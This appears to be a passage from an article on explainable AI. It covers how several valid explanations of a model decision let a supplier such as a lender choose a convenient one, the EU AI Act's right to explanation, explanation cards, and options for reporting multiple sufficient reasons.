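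When several explanations are valid, whoever supplies one can pick the one that suits them. The applicant who was rejected because she had neither savings nor a guarantor could get the loan with either. A lender that also sells savings accounts has an interest in mentioning only savings. Its explanation would be correct, and checking the counterfactual would not reveal the motive.

With attribution scores, the supplier can change the explanation by choosing the reference point. Comparing the approved applicant with someone who has only a verified income gives her income a score of zero. If the feature were citizenship instead of income, a lender could remove citizenship from the explanation by comparing her with another citizen.

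The supplier of an explanation can't leave out a fact that appears in every sufficient reason. The lender can omit savings or the guarantor, but never income. In the unanimous vote with 21 features, by contrast, any 11 votes are a sufficient reason, so the supplier can leave out any ten features. If one of the 21 features is the applicant's sex, the supplier can give a valid reason that omits it. If only 11 of the 21 votes are "yes", the supplier must include all 11. Decisions with a wide margin are therefore easier to explain selectively than close ones.

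An auditor who checks such explanations one at a time will find each one valid. They need either the full set of reasons or the rule that selected them. The 2025 paper cites two results that show further problems. Sharma and co-authors (2024) showed that a developer can build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) showed that auditing local explanations after the fact is hard.

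### The legal duty to explain

This matters most when someone contests a decision, because the supplier of the explanation is then often her opponent. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. According to Günther and colleagues' summary in the explanation cards paper, the right has these conditions:

- An organisation has made a decision using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, with one category excluded.
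- The decision has legal effects or a similarly significant impact.
- The affected person considers that impact adverse to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives her the right.

She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide them. Separately, under Article 13, the developer must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output.

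The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including Article 13. Günther and colleagues give the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, so these dates don't determine when it starts to apply. The General Data Protection Regulation also requires some form of explanation for fully automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet* in 2025.

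For the lender's applicant, "main elements" could mean one sufficient reason, the facts common to all sufficient reasons, or the whole rule, because it is not a mathematical term. A bank that reports "income and savings" has named two elements that were enough, but has left out a fact that could have replaced one of them. It is unclear from the wording, at least as the paper summarises it, whether this omission is acceptable.

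In 2025, Günther and colleagues argued that current local explainers reveal so little that it is hard to imagine they could be appropriate under the Act. This is their argument, not a court's interpretation. European standards bodies are developing technical standards for the Act, and once the EU has published references to those standards, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply.

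### Explanation cards

The 2026 paper proposes that suppliers attach an explanation card, which states in plain language where an explanation holds and which conclusions a reader shouldn't draw. For counterfactuals, the card addresses three assumptions that an applicant might make:

- Monotonicity: going further than the advice, such as saving more than the suggested amount, still works.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice still works if other features change somewhat in the meantime.
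- Stability around the input: similar applicants would get the same advice.

The second and third assumptions each include a region, defined by a lower and an upper limit for every feature. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative, but monotonicity alone is not enough.

One example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings and learns that she needs 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice still holds if she saves more and doesn't depend on her housing, but it holds only as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Changes in her job or number of dependants might also alter the decision. Without the card, she might well have opened a checking account before reapplying.

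In the paper's SHAP example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's age has a score of −0.22, and in a plot of other patients, the age score rises with age. The doctor can't infer from this that the model would give the patient a higher risk if he were older, because changing his age can also change the scores of his other features. In one of the paper's examples, the predicted risk fell with age although the age scores rose. The card therefore takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies age while holding the other features fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the two lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age.

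The same paper proves a limit on how far such a plot can mislead. If other features account for a variance of at most ε in each SHAP score within the region, a sum of one-feature functions can replace the model there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the root mean squared error could be as high as 0.1, which is large for a predicted probability.

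A supplier can produce cards automatically from text templates, and they make it harder to pass off a fragile explanation as a solid one. But the supplier still chooses which explanation to give. The savings card describes where one counterfactual holds and does not list the others, so a lender could choose the advice that suits it and still issue an accurate card. The 2026 paper leaves the question of whether cards prevent misunderstandings to future user studies.

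### Ways of reporting several explanations

A supplier could instead tell the recipient about the multiplicity itself. For the approved applicant, the main options are:

| Report | What she receives | What she can conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason with a published selection rule | "Income and savings", and the order in which the program tries to drop facts | She would keep the loan without her guarantor, and the lender didn't pick this reason specially for her | She doesn't learn that the guarantor could replace her savings |
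| All sufficient reasons | "Income and savings" and "income and guarantor", marked as a complete list | She can lose her savings or her guarantor, but not both, and not her income | The list can be far too long, and it reveals much of the model |
| Facts common to all reasons | "Income", marked as the only such fact | Losing her income alone would cost her the loan, and losing either other fact alone wouldn't | Income is not enough for approval, which she may wrongly assume |
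| Distribution over runs | The range of each SHAP score and rank | Which differences between scores are larger than the sampling error | Several times the computing, and no information about other definitions or baselines |
| Explanation card | "Income and savings", and a statement that the approval holds with or without a guarantor | Where the explanation remains valid | Extra analysis by the supplier, and no list of alternatives |

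A selection rule limits the supplier's choice of explanation and can also give the recipient information about the model. If the program tries to drop the guarantor first, the answer "income and savings" leaves the same 36 possible lending rules as it would without a published order. If another lender's program tries to drop savings first and returns the same answer, income and a guarantor would not have been enough, and only 24 lending rules are left. The supplier still chooses the order, so it should fix the order before seeing the applications.

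The features common to all sufficient reasons are easy to find even when the reasons are not. A feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction. With yes/no features, the lender can check this with one extra run of the model per feature, even for a decision with trillions of sufficient reasons. For the approved applicant, if the lender reports one sufficient reason and says that income is the only common feature, eight possible rules remain, as many as would remain after reporting the complete list of reasons. In the unanimous vote, however, no feature is common to all reasons, so the recipient learns that no single vote was decisive but gets little help in choosing among 352,716 reasons.

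A distribution over runs shows only the variation caused by the explainer's randomness. With ten random orders per run and a person who has nothing as the baseline, savings and the guarantor would often swap places in the applicant's SHAP ranking, but income would come first in more than nine runs out of ten. She could safely conclude that income has the largest score for that baseline and that the order of the other two is not meaningful. But an explainer that makes no random draws returns the same explanation every time, even when many others are valid.

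Hwang and colleagues, who recommend this kind of report, leave open how to present it to people who aren't experts.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a user study on how people respond to a range of valid answers. It compared counterfactuals that gave an interval of values, counterfactuals that gave a single value, and no explanation. When participants could see all the features, only the intervals significantly increased how often they relied on the AI, compared with no explanation. When the researchers hid key features, all the groups relied on the AI in most scenarios and at similar rates.

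The result for single points was in the same direction but not significant, so this comparison doesn't establish that intervals work better than points. An interval also gives a range around one kind of change, not a list of different reasons. Greater reliance on the AI is desirable only when the AI is right. To find out whether applicants benefit from seeing several reasons, a lender would therefore have to test whether they predict the model better or make better decisions.
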